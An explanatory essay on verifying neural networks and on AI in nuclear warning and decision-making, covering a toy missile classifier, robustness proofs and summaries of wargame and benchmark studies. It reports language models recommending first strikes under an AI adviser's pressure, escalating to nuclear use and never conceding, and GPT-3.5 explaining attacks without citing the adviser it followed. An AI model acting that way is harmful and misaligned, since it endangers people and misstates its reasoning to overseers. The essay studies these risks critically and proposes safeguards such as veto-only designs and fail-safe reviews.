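Most modern machine learning uses neural networks, which pass their inputs through layers of simple calculations called units. Training sets the numbers in those calculations. A toy network with two units can show what verification tools do. It judges an object from its brightness *b* and speed *v*, both on a scale from 0 to 10:

```
h1    = max(0, b + v − 6)
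h2    = max(0, b − v)
score = h1 − h2 − 1
label = "missile" if score > 0, otherwise "harmless"
```

The second unit lowers the score of objects that are bright but slow, as a reflection might be. Suppose the sensors report an object with *b* = 5 and *v* = 5. Then *h1* is 4, *h2* is 0 and the score is 3, so the label is "missile".

The property that engineers most often try to prove is *robustness*, which means that the label stays the same within a small distance of a given input. For a distance of 0.5, the specification is:

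```
{ 4.5 ≤ b ≤ 5.5 and 4.5 ≤ v ≤ 5.5 }
run the network
{ label = "missile" }
```

To prove this, we can work out how low the score could go. The sum *b* + *v* is at least 9, so *h1* is at least 3. The difference *b* − *v* is at most 1, so *h2* is at most 1. The score is therefore at least 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, which is above zero, so the label is "missile" for all of the infinitely many inputs in that range.

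The same method fails for a distance of 0.8. It gives *h1* ≥ 2.4 and *h2* ≤ 1.6, so all it can say is that the score is at least −0.2. But the label doesn't actually change. The method was too pessimistic because it combined the lowest *h1*, which needs a low *b*, with the highest *h2*, which needs a high *b*. One can fix this by splitting the proof into two cases:

```
if b ≤ v:   score = b + v − 7                  ≥ 4.2 + 4.2 − 7 = 1.4
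if b > v:   score = (b + v − 6) − (b − v) − 1
                  = 2v − 7                     ≥ 8.4 − 7       = 1.4
```

Each unit may require such a split, so a network with *n* units can have up to 2ⁿ cases. For 300 units, that number has 91 digits. Verification tools avoid most of the splits by finding tighter bounds.

In 2017 researchers at Stanford verified properties of neural networks with 300 units each, which advised unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. By 2022 the yearly competition for verification tools included an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, the values a network learns in training. Some of the checks on it allowed only one pixel of the image to change. Large language models are far bigger. ERNIE 4.5, which researchers have tested on nuclear decisions, has 300 billion parameters, more than 2,000 times as many as the classifier.

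Faster tools will not solve the main problem, deciding what to prove. The collision networks had useful specifications because these could be derived from geometry. For example, if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise that there is no conflict. Nobody can similarly describe a missile attack as a set of brightness values, speeds and radar echoes. The toy network's specification doesn't describe one either, since it requires only that certain inputs get the label "missile".

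If a sunlit cloud produced readings of 5 and 5, the network would classify it as a missile, and the proof would guarantee the same error for every similar cloud. Robustness makes the network's answers more consistent, whether they are right or wrong. If the object were a research rocket, the label would be correct, but there would be no attack. The world models that Dalrymple and colleagues propose would have the same problem.

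The proof also covers only a small share of the possible inputs. The first range contains 1% of the toy network's possible inputs. For an image with 1,000 pixels, a proof that let each pixel vary over a tenth of its range would cover one part in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the possible images. Most of the remaining images are noise, but some would show clouds or rockets unlike any in the training data.

The network's own confidence won't identify these cases, because it measures how far the score is from zero, not how similar the input is to the training data. A common way to turn a score into a probability is 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which gives 95% for the object with readings of 5 and 5. An object with readings of 10 and 10 has a score of 13 and gets 99.9998%. If no missile in the training data exceeded 7 on either scale, the network is most confident about an object unlike any it was trained on.

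Engineers can get a more useful guarantee by letting the network veto a launch but never start one. The proof that the toy launch rule never fires without enough tracks from both sensors then still holds whatever the network has learned, just as it does with an officer's veto. This design allows software that discards false tracks but not software that adds its own. The drawback is that an enemy who can fool the network might hide a real attack.

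### Could a language model supply the missing judgement?

Large language models learn from large amounts of text, so they have the kind of general knowledge that the officers of 1960 and 1983 used. A model given the day's news could flag that the enemy's leader is in New York, or that five missiles would be a strange first strike, without anyone having to write a rule about state visits beforehand. This answers one objection to automated judgement, but a system can have the relevant facts and still weigh them badly.

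The famous false alarms are hard to use as tests of a model. If its training data included accounts of the Petrov incident, it may give the correct answer only because the outcome was in that data.

One small student experiment instead put 113 people and two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, through a series of invented crises between the United States and North Korea. In the last crisis, the warning data looked fairly harmless, but an AI adviser put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended striking first. Without the adviser, neither model attacked in any of its ten runs. With an adviser that had been right until then, GPT-3.5 attacked in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Among the people, the share who attacked rose from 9% to 31%. GPT-3.5 explained five of its nine attacks by citing the warning data, without mentioning the adviser. Ten runs per model is a small sample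 and the models are long out of date, but the result is a reason to doubt that one AI system will reliably catch another's mistake.

Tests of newer models have focused on escalation. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by international relations specialists. They varied the wording and the country the model was advising to produce 9,514 prompts, and ran each one five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose among five options, from no escalation to the use of nuclear weapons.

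Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers to these scenarios. Nuclear threats were more common, and the two together made up 8% to 23% of each model's answers. The combined rate was about 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, a gap that may partly reflect real policy differences.

The answers were also inconsistent. On average, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some of this inconsistency comes from the test, which used a setting that lets answers vary at random and shuffled the options each time. Engineers could make a model more consistent by changing the setting, but this would not make it more accurate. Gemini gave the most consistent answers and also chose nuclear use most often.

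A model's advice can also depend on the language it reasons in. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which a model advises one of two countries and can win immediately by launching, with no risk of retaliation. The instructions were meant to be identical in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. A model whose advice changes with the language is poorly suited to judging alarms, because the language of a report has no bearing on whether the alarm is real.

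None of these scenarios required judging whether a warning was true. The benchmark's five options also did not include requesting more information, which an officer with a doubtful alarm often needs. A benchmark of false alarms would be easier to grade, because each alarm would have a correct answer.

### Twenty-one simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 multi-turn games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows how often each model reached four levels of escalation.

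| Payne | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

The effect of deadlines is especially relevant to launch on warning, which always has one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and rarely used nuclear weapons in them. It won six of its eight games with a deadline and used tactical nuclear weapons in every one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, a model that seems cautious in a test without a deadline may behave differently when it has six minutes to decide.

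Payne also simulated accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that had taken the action knew the escalation was unintended. A critique on the online forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 such accidents in the 21 games. Two of the three all-out wars started this way, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Accidents therefore account for all of GPT-5.2's 14% in the table.

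The critique objects that the accidents could only make a crisis worse, and that Payne's totals include them as the models' behaviour. The complaint about the totals is fair, but the rule represents a real danger, because a leader who deliberately stops just short of all-out war leaves no margin for a technical fault.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games like Payne's are evidence about language models, not about how human leaders would act. They are not surprised that the models escalate, because the classic books on nuclear strategy are largely about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to make deterrence work. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts don't enter the training data. If this is right, the models have learned a distorted picture of how states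 behave, which is another model error that comes from the data.

Other games have gone differently. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players run two nuclear-armed states with a long border dispute. At first the players avoided war over several turns, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson had expected more escalation and concluded that nobody yet knows what causes it.

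Until somebody does, a language model is better suited to suggesting explanations than to choosing among them. It could give the duty officers a list of harmless events that might have produced the readings on their screens, and they could check each against the sensors. A wrong suggestion would waste time, which is serious when the officers have only minutes, but it could not start a war by itself. The critique of Payne's study similarly suggests that future treaties might let outside AI systems veto an escalation but never begin one.

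### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. These reviews are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of nuclear weapons and related systems, meant to minimise the risk of accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Isabelle Williams, who wrote the proposal, argues that AI may undermine three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that governments can adequately test and validate the technology.

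She also points out that most people who build advanced AI don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators and officials don't understand advanced AI. A review team would need both kinds of specialist. It would also have to examine systems outside the command network, because an intelligence program that nobody classifies as nuclear can influence how a president interprets a warning.

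Reviewers can't prove that a learned system will recognise every false alarm, but they can check things that a proof leaves out. They could find out which recordings and simulations the system learned from, who labelled them, whether the same simulations were used to test it, and whether it can raise an alarm or only dismiss one. They could also test it on false alarms that its developers had never seen, and check whether officers can still assess a warning when the system is switched off.

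The timing of reviews would have to change too. A conventional program stays the same until somebody edits it, but engineers may retrain a network whenever they have new data, and each round of training can cause errors on inputs that it used to classify correctly. A review every few years would then describe a version no longer in use, so the government would have to repeat at least the tests before each new version went into service.
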